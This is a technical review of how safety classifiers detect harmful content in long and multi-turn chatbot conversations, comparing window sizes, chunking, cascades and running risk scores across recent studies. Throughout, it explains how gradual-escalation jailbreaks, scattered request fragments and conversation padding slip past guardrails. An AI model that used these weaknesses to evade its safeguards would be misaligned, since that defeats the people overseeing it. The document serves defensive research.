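Training on long prompts helped much less with multi-turn attacks, which are artificial conversations where the user starts with harmless or ambiguous security questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The attention probe's miss rate fell only from 35.9% to 29.3%, and its false positive rate on harmless conversations of the same kind rose from 3.3% to 4.9%. The long training prompts were single requests surrounded by code, so the probe learned little from them about how a conversation escalates, and its training data still included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

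The false positive rates here are imprecise because the test set was small. The rates are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that the test had 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so the rise from 3.3% to 4.9% is one extra false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far fewer attacks (13.5%) but wrongly flagged 12 of the 61 harmless conversations.

A cascade combines a cheap classifier, here a probe, with an expensive one, here Gemini. The developer sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. In another comparison, a cascade outperformed Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain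 than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade helps only if the probe gives intermediate scores to the cases it would get wrong. If dilution pushes a long attack's score below the lower threshold, the attack never reaches Gemini. The probe therefore has to handle long inputs before the larger model can help.

### Shortening the conversation instead

A developer can also make conversations resemble the short prompts that guardrails were already trained on. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) removed the chatbot's replies and wrote the user's messages as a hyphenated list, a numbered list or a piece of Python code. Either list format cut the average test conversation from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. Kim trained three guardrails on 779 conversations in these formats, about half of them harmful, and compared them with baseline versions that read full conversations. The comparison used SafeDialBench, a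 collection of 2,037 multi-turn attacks. The table gives average recall over three runs.

| Guardrail | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |

The hyphenated list raised Qwen3Guard's recall by 38.9 points and lowered Llama Guard 3's by 51 points. Kim gives no false positive rates for this test, and a guardrail that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. Qwen3Guard may have become better at recognising attacks or just started to flag most lists with hyphens. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the numbered list contains the same messages and recall on it was only 33.6%.

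The only false positive rates come from a smaller test of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, with one training run of Llama Guard 3. Recall was 98.0% in every format, and the false positive rate was 1.1% or 2.2%, which is one or two conversations. The same guardrail caught less than a quarter of the attacks in SafeDialBench, so high recall on one set of attacks can be a poor predictor of recall on another. The test did not measure Qwen3Guard's false positives.

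Kim also removed the replies and reformatted the user's messages at the same time. Testing the user's messages alone in the normal chat format would show which change mattered. Removing the replies is risky because the guardrail can no longer detect whether the chatbot refused or gave the user dangerous instructions.

The compressed data needed 93 times fewer tokens to prepare and train on, although the comparison favors compression. Kim's estimate for full conversations includes training on every partial conversation from the first turn onwards, as well as having a language model write the replies. For a conversation with *n* turns, *U* tokens per user message and *R* per reply, the training alone takes *n*(*n* + 1)(*U* + *R*)/2 tokens, compared with *n*(*U* + *R*) for training on the complete conversation once. A company with recorded conversations already has the replies and could train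 on only a few of the partial conversations.

### Choosing the training data

Harmful and harmless training examples should cover the same range of lengths. If most of the long examples are attacks, the classifier can use length as a sign of an attack. The harmful passage should also appear in different positions, as in the long prompts that Kramár and colleagues built. Developers who lack the compute to train on long inputs can use a pooling rule that works on short stretches of text, but they should still include long harmless inputs when they set the threshold. Running a finished classifier on a few hundred of these takes far less compute than training on them. If it flags none of 300, its false positive rate on such inputs is probably below 1%.

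Training examples should have the same format as the inputs the classifier will receive in use, including earlier replies, retrieved passages and tool results. Adding more formats can reduce recall when there are few examples. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard on three formats together, recall on hyphenated lists was 31.4%, compared with 93.8% after training on hyphenated lists alone. Training should therefore start with the production format and add others only if a test shows that they help.

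For each suspected cue, developers can count the harmful and harmless training examples with and without it. WildGuard's data had no harmful replies that contained a refusal. Developers can fill such a gap with conversations in which the chatbot refuses and then complies. Adding harmful requests phrased as polite questions and harmless ones phrased as commands would weaken the keyword cues that Tasawong and colleagues found.

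Harmless examples that are hard to classify work best when paired with harmful ones that use the same vocabulary. For example, a request to test one's own server for a flaw can be paired with a request to use that flaw to break into someone else's server. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training probes on such pairs, and a small pilot study found a substantial improvement on prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Multi-turn data also needs these pairs, matching security discussions that escalate into an attack with similar discussions that don't.

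These examples should not determine the threshold by themselves, because they are much rarer in real traffic than in the training data. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a hard negative. It also helps to hold out at least one kind of conversation from training, such as chats from a different product, and test on it before release. A classifier that does well on familiar conversations and badly on the held-out ones has probably learned cues specific to its training data.

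## Choosing how much of the conversation to score at once

A developer who can't retrain a classifier on long conversations can still choose how much text it scores at once. Splitting a conversation into short pieces limits dilution. But it removes context that may determine the right label, and it produces many scores per conversation, each of which can be a false alarm.

### Five ways to divide a conversation

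| What each score covers | Harm it can detect | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The last message only | An explicit request in the newest message | Anything earlier |
| Each message separately | An explicit request in any message | A message whose meaning depends on another |
| A sliding window of recent messages | Harm within a short exchange | Harm built from messages far apart |
| Non-overlapping chunks | Harm inside one chunk | An exchange that a boundary cuts in two |
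| The full history | In principle, everything | In practice, a short passage that the rest dilutes |

The three middle options give several scores per conversation, and developers usually keep the highest. Some attacks defeat all three options. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text and have the chatbot put them together, so no single piece contains the request.

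The options also differ in how many tokens the classifier must process. Suppose a user sends 100 messages of 50 tokens each, and the classifier runs after every message. Scoring only the new message takes 5,000 tokens in total, a sliding window of five messages takes 24,500, and the full history takes 252,500, unless the developer stores and reuses earlier computations.

Overlapping the windows keeps more exchanges in one piece. If each window covers *W* messages and a new one starts every *d* messages, any exchange of up to *W* − *d* + 1 messages fits inside at least one window. With 50-message windows and no overlap, *d* is also 50, so only an exchange of one message is certain to fit, and a boundary splits a five-message exchange about 8% of the time. Starting a window every 25 messages raises the limit to 26 messages and doubles the number of windows.

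In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) collected about 2 million messages from Roblox, a game platform popular with children, and split them into 38,856 units of 50 lines. They reasoned that 50 lines would keep enough of an exchange together to follow its intent, but be short enough for human reviewers and for language models that process the middle of long inputs poorly. On 2,000 human-labelled units, their best model had a recall of 71% and a precision of 31%.

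Scoring single messages would have worked badly there, because users whose messages the platform had blocked often split the same content over several lines. But the game servers held up to 48 players, so 50 lines of public chat could contain only a few lines from any one exchange. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging windows of conversation, but they doubt that it would be practical for a platform with millions of users to do this continuously for everyone. They suggest doing it only for users whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked.

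### Windows of different lengths compared

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, compared window lengths using GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to the user's text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each of the chatbot's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. In a model trained to refuse, harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients on a small set of parameters. GradSafe averages the gradients of known harmful prompts into a reference, then scores new text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The method requires access to the chatbot's parameters, but it can flag a request before the chatbot replies.

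To apply GradSafe to conversations, the researchers removed the chatbot's replies, scored a window ending at each user message, and kept the highest score. For the full-history version, they joined all the user's messages and scored them once.

The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks, in which people had spread a harmful request over several messages. The harmless set was 2,000 real WildChat conversations, sampled to have similar numbers of user turns. Without this matching, a classifier could tell the two sets apart by length alone. In one public test set described in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), every conversation in one class has three user turns and every conversation in the other has one, so a program that counts turns gets a perfect score.

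The table shows the detector's results on two chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. "Caught" is the share of attacks flagged at a threshold that also flags 10% of the harmless conversations.

| User messages per window | Llama: ROC-AUC | Llama: caught | Qwen: ROC-AUC | Qwen: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.561 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.564 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.573 | 12.9% |
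| 7 | 0.736 | – | 0.555 | 10.1% |
| Full history | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.591 | 9.7% |

On Llama, scoring each message separately worked best. Its advantage over three-message windows was 0.049 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.064), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Short windows also worked best on the longest conversations, those with seven or more user turns, where ROC-AUC was 0.862 for windows of one or two messages, 0.837 for three and 0.741 for the full history.

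Even the best setting is far from usable. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 50.8% of attacks but flags 10% of harmless conversations, only about one in 200 of its flags will be correct. The true performance may be slightly better, because Sheta and Masoudi kept some WildChat conversations containing jailbreak templates in the harmless set as part of real traffic.

They attribute the decline to dilution, since each unrelated message moves the gradient away from the reference. They tried three ways of subtracting the context's contribution, which should help if dilution is the only cause, but all three lowered ROC-AUC for three-message windows, from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. Building the reference from multi-turn attacks didn't help either, though that trial used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. The context and the harmful message apparently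 affect the gradient in ways that simple subtraction can't separate.

### Where short windows fail

On Qwen, every setting was close to guessing, and the full history had the highest ROC-AUC. Sheta and Masoudi conclude that the best window depends on the model. But this result is weak evidence for longer windows, because the confidence intervals for one message and the full history overlap. At a 10% false positive rate, scoring single messages did better, as it did on Llama. It caught 14.5% of attacks, compared with 9.7% for the full history and 10% for flagging conversations at random.

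The type of attack made a larger difference. Sheta and Masoudi also used an automated attacker that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, and it produced 149 successful attacks on Llama. ROC-AUC was 0.50 for single messages, 0.31 for three-message windows and 0.32 for the full history, so with the longer inputs the attacks generally scored lower than ordinary chats. The user's messages in these attacks are neutral and formal, and the harmful material appears mostly in the chatbot's replies, which the detector never receives.

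Conversation length may explain part of the result. These attacks had a median of three user turns, and most of the harmless chats had more, so the harmless chats had more chances to get a high maximum score. But the full-history version doesn't take a maximum, and it did almost as badly as the three-message windows.

Short windows therefore seem to work when at least one message is recognisably harmful by itself. More history can help a different detector. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 77% to 89% when its detector scored all the user's messages so far instead of only the current one.

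### Thresholds set on artificial chats

Sheta and Masoudi first tested the detector against 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking and travel. With three-message windows, ROC-AUC was 0.98. The threshold that gave the best F1 flagged 16 of these artificial conversations (8.7%), but it flagged 90.9% of the real WildChat conversations.

The content of the real chats must have contributed more to the false alarms than the number of windows did. The full history gives only one score per conversation, yet its threshold flagged 15.3% of artificial chats and 90.7% of real ones. Real users write role-play, angry messages and technical instructions, and some of this resembles an attack. The real chats also had more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm, because the artificial ones were mostly two turns long.

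Other classifiers can be less sensitive to the change. Mishra and colleagues report that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had a ROC-AUC of about 1.0 on artificial conversations. On attacks written by people and real harmless chats of the same length, Llama Guard 3's score fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997.

Thresholds set on real chats seem to carry over much better. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and two of their systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Both rates are below the target but within a factor of three of it.

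### The cost of taking the maximum

Keeping the highest window score is maximum pooling, so long conversations raise more false alarms. If each harmless window has a probability *p* of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless conversation with *n* windows escapes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To keep this at 1%, *p* has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/*n*), which is very close to 1% divided by *n*.

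| Windows | Conversations flagged if *p* = 0.1% | Per-window rate needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.001% |

A developer who wants to flag only 1% of harmless conversations with 1,000 windows can therefore allow just one false alarm per 100,000 windows. This requires a higher threshold than short conversations do, so the classifier misses more harm.

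Real windows aren't independent, because neighbouring windows share messages and a conversation often keeps the same subject and style. Whatever the dependence, the rate per conversation must be between *p* and *n* × *p*, which is 0.1% to 10% for 100 windows at 0.1%. Positive correlation usually makes it lower than it would be if the windows were independent. Suppose all the false alarms come from the 1% of users who work in computer security, and each of their windows has a 10% chance of raising one. The average per window is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of conversations with 100 windows are flagged, instead of 9.5%. However, nearly every long conversation from those users is flagged.

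*LongGuard* split inputs into chunks of equal length, ran six guardrails on each chunk, and labelled the whole input unsafe if any chunk was. With 64-word chunks, the average false positive rate was 22% for 4 chunks, 31% for 16, 44% for 64 and 75% for 512. If every extra chunk had carried the same independent risk of a false positive as those between 4 and 16, the rate for 512 chunks would have been above 99%. The rate grew more slowly than that, as one would expect if errors were correlated across chunks, but averaging six guardrails with different error rates also flattens the curve.

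The filler was the same pre-filtered Wikipedia text as before, so the false positive rate could rise faster on ordinary conversations.

### Chunking and sharper attention

Despite the false alarms, chunking was the more effective of two remedies that *LongGuard* tested without retraining any guardrail. It directly undoes dilution, because a 100-word harmful passage is 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 20% of a 512-word chunk.

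The other remedy, attention sharpening, changes the guardrail's internal computation. In the heads that best pick out harmful text, it divides the attention scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between scores before softmax turns them into weights. In the earlier example with 30,000 neutral tokens, dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles the gap, so each harmful token has 400 (20²) times the weight of a neutral one instead of 20 times. The harmful tokens' share of the attention rises from 1.3% to 21%.

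For both remedies, the team chose settings for each guardrail from a table, based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. The guardrail first judged the whole input, and the team applied the remedy only if the verdict was "safe". They filled in the table using part of their own benchmark, then tested those settings on the rest and on four other sets of long inputs. The score below is the average over all five tests, using F1 for three and recall for the two that contain only attacks.

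| Guardrail | Change with chunking | Change with sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing, mainly because they already did well on these tests. Part of YuFeng-XGuard's gain has little to do with dilution. Before chunking, 88% of its replies on one attack set were unreadable because it imitated the examples in the prompt. Chunking raised its recall on that set from 11% to 100%, which accounts for about 18 of the 22.7 points it gained.

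The averages also give little weight to false positives, which can't occur on the two tests that contain only attacks. On the team's own benchmark, chunking raised the average false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. A fairer test of either remedy would compare it with the plain guardrail after lowering the guardrail's threshold until both had the same false positive rate.

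Chunk size also matters more than F1 suggests. At 32,768 words, F1 was 76.1 with 64-word chunks and 77.5 with 512-word chunks, but the smaller chunks flagged 75% of harmless inputs and the larger ones 35%. F1 changes little when false positives double because more than half of the items in this benchmark are harmful. On real traffic, where harm is rare, the larger chunks would be far better. They also split about 19% of 100-word harmful passages, while 64-word chunks split all of them.

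At the shortest length, 256 words, chunking lowered the average F1 from 82.7 to at most 81.9, so short inputs are better left whole. Beyond that, careful tuning added little, since a single fixed setting for each guardrail gave 20.4 points of the 21.8-point gain.

Chunking used 1.4 times as many tokens as one ordinary call at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. Sharpening used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many, but it works only if the developer can change the guardrail's internal computations. Chunking works on any guardrail, including one rented from another company.

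### Other ways to combine the scores

Requiring at least two suspicious windows to raise an alarm reduces false alarms. With 100 independent windows and a 0.1% false-positive rate for each, the chance of a false alarm falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. But harm confined to a single window no longer raises an alarm.

The reduction is much smaller when windows overlap. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier system that scores sliding windows of 50 messages and raises an alarm when five of the last ten are positive. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their messages, so one misleading passage can easily turn five of them positive. On 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones, three versions of the system caught every grooming chat with a precision of 12% to 22%, which implies that they wrongly flagged 2% to 4%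 of the ordinary chats. Those ordinary chats averaged only 36 messages. Precision was 2% to 5% when alarms at harmless messages in grooming chats also counted as false.

Developers with enough labelled conversations can train a second model to combine the pieces. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts each message to 256 tokens and converts it separately into a list of numbers. A small transformer then processes the lists for the latest 24 messages and can also draw on individual tokens. Encoding 24 messages of 256 tokens separately requires each attention head to compare about 1.6 million pairs of tokens, versus about 38 million if the messages were joined into one 6,144-token input.

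On 14,038 conversations, this system caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. When the team replaced the small transformer with a plain average of the messages' lists, recall fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%. Both versions used the same information about each message, so the averaging caused the worse results.

The comparison also included Llama 3.3 70B, which caught only 36.2% of jailbreaks when it read the last four messages. When it read the full conversation and took a majority vote of three judgments, it caught 37.0%, with about as many false positives. Training probably made more difference than the amount of text, since Hu and colleagues trained their own system on 98,626 labelled conversations.

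### Setting the window and threshold on real traffic

A developer should start with a random sample of presumed harmless conversations from the product, including long ones. People should review the highest-scoring conversations, because some will be real attacks. The harmful conversations should have a similar range of lengths and include both explicit requests and gradual escalation, with results reported separately for each type.

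The next step is to score all of these with several window sizes, such as one, three and ten messages, and with the full history. The right comparison is recall at the false positive rate acceptable for the product. Choosing by ROC-AUC would have selected the full history on Qwen, even though scoring single messages caught more attacks at the threshold tested. If short windows work best for explicit requests and the full history works best for gradual attacks, the developer can run both and give each half of the acceptable false positive rate. Two classifiers that each flag 0.5% of harmless conversations will together flag at most 1%.

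Overlapping consecutive windows by half is a reasonable default. It doubles the computation but keeps any exchange up to half a window long within a single window. The developer can start by using the highest window score as the score for the conversation. If false alarms are too frequent, the developer can require two positive windows that don't overlap, after checking how many attacks produce only one.

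The developer should set thresholds using the highest score in each harmless conversation, because the formula that assumes independent windows will usually be wrong. The developer groups the conversations by number of windows, say 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and more than 100, and sets a threshold for each group. If a group has 2,000 harmless conversations and the target false positive rate is 1%, the threshold is the score that only 20 of them exceed. Because of random variation, the true rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.4%. A target of 0.1% needs 20,000 conversations for the same relative precision.

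An attacker can exploit length-aware thresholds by adding harmless messages until the conversation moves into a group with a higher threshold. A cascade reduces the need for length-aware thresholds. Suppose its first classifier uses the same threshold at every length and wrongly flags 0.1% of windows. Then 63% of harmless conversations with 1,000 independent windows will have at least one flag, but the average across all of these conversations is only one flagged window each. The second classifier can check the flagged windows together with the messages around them. If it clears 99% of the false alarms, about 1% of these long conversations remain flagged.

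Before the system blocks anything, it should run silently on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with a two-stage system like this one. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05%. A developer should repeat the calibration whenever the underlying model changes, especially if the detector uses the model's internals. When Sheta and Masoudi applied the threshold set for Llama to Qwen, the detector flagged between 39% and 83% of harmless conversations, depending on the window.

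## Catching harm that no single message contains

A classifier that sees only a few messages at a time can miss a multi-turn jailbreak, because each message may look ordinary. The meaning of a chatbot's reply can also depend on the question. "Yes, and he'll never notice" is fine if the user is hiding a birthday present, but alarming if they are installing a tracking app on a partner's phone.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, measured how soon such attacks become detectable. They ran an automated multi-turn attack against two small chatbots protected by a defence that reads the conversation as well as the latest message. The defence first refused at turn one in 18.0% of attacks on one chatbot and 29.1% on the other. In most of the remaining attacks, it first refused at turn two. The second message may have been more explicit than the first, so this doesn't prove that the defence needed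 the history. Testing that requires comparing classifiers with and without the earlier messages.

### A detector that improved with history

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* makes this comparison with a detector called JDPI. The detector uses a sentence encoder, a small language model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Its developers first trained the encoder on pairs of texts, moving texts of the same class (harmful or harmless) closer together and texts of different classes further apart. They then sorted the texts of each class into 4 to 12 clusters and kept the centre of each as a "prototype". JDPI gives a new text a higher score the closer it is to the nearest harmful prototype relative to the nearest harmless one.

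The test used 896 conversations. In the 568 attacks, users disguised sensitive words and spread their instructions over several messages. Of the harmless conversations, 168 were ordinary and 160 contained alarming words. JDPI scored either the latest user message or all the user's messages so far, and the developers counted a conversation as flagged if any of its scores exceeded the threshold.

| | Latest message only | All user messages so far |
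|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 89.3% |
| Attacks missed | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 51.2% | 22.0% |
| – ordinary | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| – with alarming words | 75.0% | 45.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 168 to 72, while missed attacks fell only from 36 to 24. The developers tested the encoder after each of five extra rounds of training. History reduced false alarms every time, but it increased missed attacks after two of the five rounds.

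### Why history helped here

JDPI's training is one likely reason. Each attack in this collection also exists as a single complete prompt, and the developers used complete prompts to choose the threshold. By the end of a conversation, the user's combined messages closely resemble such a prompt, while a single message is only a fragment of one. Adding history therefore made the input more like the training data, whereas in most of the earlier experiments it had the opposite effect. JDPI's accuracy on the complete prompts was 89.7%, almost the same as with history.

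Dilution was probably also weak, because most messages in these attacks contribute to the request, so including them adds evidence of harm, unlike including encyclopedia articles or unrelated chat. Attacks that escalate through neutral questions can be much harder to detect. The gradient-based detector that Sheta and Masoudi tested generally scored them below ordinary chats when given more of the conversation.

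The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since both versions used the same threshold. A higher threshold for single messages would have reduced false alarms but missed more attacks. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would show how much of the 12-point gain in accuracy remains. The threshold did matter for an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, which flagged every conversation whether or not it was given the history.

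Even with history, JDPI would need a second check in practice. At these error rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer alarming words than this test set, but finding no false alarms in 168 ordinary conversations is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 2%.

### A running score

Rereading the whole history after every message takes more compute as a conversation grows. It takes less compute to score each message once and keep a running score in which older messages count for less. For example, the new running score could be 0.8 times the old one plus the risk score of the latest message, with an alarm when it exceeds 1.

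| Turn | Risk of the message | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.15 |

The score crosses the threshold at turn five, even though no message has a risk above 0.4. But a harmless conversation on a sensitive subject can cross it too. If a nurse asks about overdoses and every message has a risk of 0.25, the running score reaches 0.99 at turn seven and 1.04 at turn eight. With a constant risk *r*, the score approaches *r*/(1 − 0.8), or 5*r*, so a conversation will eventually raise an alarm if the risk of each message stays above 0.2, but never if it stays below that.

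How quickly the score fades determines how far apart risky messages can be and still trigger an alarm. Suppose three messages with zero risk follow each message with a risk of 0.4. The running score then never rises above 0.68. If the developer raises the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.9, the score crosses 1 at the fifth risky message, but the nurse's conversation now triggers an alarm at turn five instead of turn eight. The developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but this also delays the detection of attacks.

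A running score also can't detect harm if every message scores zero, because it only adds up the risks the classifier finds in individual messages.

### Tracking the state of the conversation

The framework that Mishra and colleagues call Conversational Risk Accumulation adds three measurements of the conversation as a whole:

- **Drift** is the distance between the meaning of the user's opening request and a summary of the conversation so far.
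- **Accumulated information** covers what the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place. More sensitive details count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile fills up, because the formula squares the share of details revealed. Leaving sensitivity aside, one of six details about a person gives 1/36, or 0.03, and five of six give 25/36, or 0.69.
- **The compliance gradient** is the trend in refusals over the last six turns. It rises when a chatbot that refused earlier requests starts to comply.

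The simplest version rescales these and adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Mishra and colleagues tested it on artificial conversations of eight user turns, pairing each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic. Its ROC-AUC was 0.598, and at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. On attempts to gather information about a person, its ROC-AUC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. In the harmless counterparts to these attempts, users asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the name detector recognised those names more often than the invented ones in the attacks.

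They also trained a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size list of numbers after each turn. Its inputs are the three measurements and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from an existing filter for single messages. The network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993, but this fell to 0.829 after a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations, so the network had partly memorised their wording. A second version, trained so that its internal state would not reveal the type of attack, scored 0.919 on both sets.

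Neither version reliably detected types of attack it had not been trained on. When the team trained the first version on two of the three original types and tested it on the third, ROC-AUC was 1.000 for one type, 0.447 for another and 0.000 for the last. A value of zero means that every attack scored lower than every harmless conversation. When the team trained the second version on four of five types and tested it on the fifth, ROC-AUC averaged 0.647.

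The networks did better on 750 attacks written by people and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns. The second version had a ROC-AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.997 for Qwen3Guard when given the whole conversation. However, with the threshold set on artificial conversations, the first version caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats.

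Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on real chats instead. They report that the second version then caught every artificial attack in the test set without flagging any of 1,000 real chats. This result looks fragile because a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 chats, while one of 0.492 flagged none. A small shift in scores could therefore make the detector go from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold, which is impossible if both figures come from the same scores.

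### How early and at what cost

A classifier that flags an attack only after the chatbot has given a harmful answer is of limited use for prevention. Mishra and colleagues therefore report time-to-detect, the number of turns remaining when the score first crosses the threshold, so a higher number means earlier detection. Their paper counts these turns up to the start of the attack in one place and up to the end of the conversation in another, but the reported results count to the end of the conversation. On the original artificial conversations, the first network flagged attacks with an average of 1.83 turns left and the second with 3.65.

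The second network also flagged 29.2% of the harmless conversations, compared with 0.8% for the first, which may explain much of why it detected attacks earlier. A program that flagged every conversation at the first message would have the best possible time-to-detect, so the measure is useful only together with recall and the false positive rate. Operators would learn more if time-to-detect were counted from the first harmful step and missed attacks were reported separately.

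The published program keeps a small state, which should save computation, but it recomputes the three measurements over the whole conversation after every turn. This takes 73 milliseconds per turn at eight turns and 1,743 at 128, although the recurrent network itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. The running state therefore saved almost no time in this test compared with a small version of Llama Guard 3, which processed a complete eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds. Storing earlier results could make the program much faster on long conversations.

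### Combining a running score with the full history

Ma and colleagues use a running score but also reread the history at every turn. Using three separate prompts, a language model rates the latest message from 1 to 5, judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and judges whether the chatbot's last reply could help someone cause harm. The scoring formula multiplies the effect of the second and third judgments by 1 − (*R* − 1)/4, where *R* is the rating of the latest message. Context therefore counts fully when the latest message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when it has the maximum rating (*R* = 5). The score gets an extra penalty if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns. If the score exceeds 3.5, the system refuses the request and everything the user sends afterwards.

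The team then removed parts of the defence to measure what each contributed. The table shows how often the automated attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Latest message only | 33.3% |
| Latest message and last reply | 26.1% |
| Latest message and history | 17.1% |
| All three | 1.6% |

This is strong evidence that using context can catch attacks that checking each message alone misses. The order of the messages mattered less than their content. In a test with a different attack, shuffling the history raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one chatbot and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

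The defence's false alarm rate is less certain. The team measured unnecessary refusals on single harmless prompts, where the rate rose from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama 3 8B. Single prompts have no history, so this test can't show how often the defence would refuse a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject. Such a mistake would be serious because the system would refuse the rest of the conversation. The defence is also slow. It took about 15 seconds per turn on one chatbot and 22 on the other, and the history check accounted for 9.6 and 17.2 of those seconds.

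### Judging a reply together with its request

The smallest useful piece of context is often the request that a reply answers. BeaverTails, a public dataset, labels each question and answer as a pair because the safety of the answer depends on the question. After training on such pairs, the JDPI classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.877 on them, compared with 0.704 for Llama Guard 3 without extra training. JDPI's accuracy on the pairs was 80.5% after this training, but 61.1% or 68.5% when it was trained on single prompts instead, depending on the prompt collection. A classifier built for requests therefore needs new training before it can judge whole exchanges.

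These results don't include a test on the answers alone, so they can't show how much the questions helped. *SEA-SafeguardBench* compares results with and without the request. At least for harmful requests, including the request lowered Llama Guard 3's miss rate by more than it raised the false alarm rate.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard guardrail, and found higher scores on conversations than on single requests or statements. They left out five guardrails with very low scores. Of the other 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations about computer code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average improvement of over 5%. They attribute the improvement to the additional context, including the chatbot's replies.

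This is limited evidence that context helps, because the team did not report scores for the same requests with and without the surrounding conversation, and the harm in the conversations may be more obvious. The benchmark's conversations reveal the user's intent gradually, so a guardrail may need only the last message to recognise the harm. Running the guardrails on those last messages alone would show whether the earlier ones helped.

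### Training on the moment a conversation becomes harmful

A classifier that reads a whole conversation still has to learn which part makes it harmful. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to teach this for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Harm in these conversations depends heavily on context. For example, one of the paper's 13 categories of harm is infidelity, which includes a companion in an established relationship with the user declaring its love for someone else. The same words would not count as infidelity from a chatbot without such a relationship.

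In one experiment, a language model played users who pressed ten models towards harmful behaviour. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. In 83.6% of the harmful seven-turn conversations, the first reply was still harmless. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so the rise doesn't show that later replies are more dangerous. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain one.

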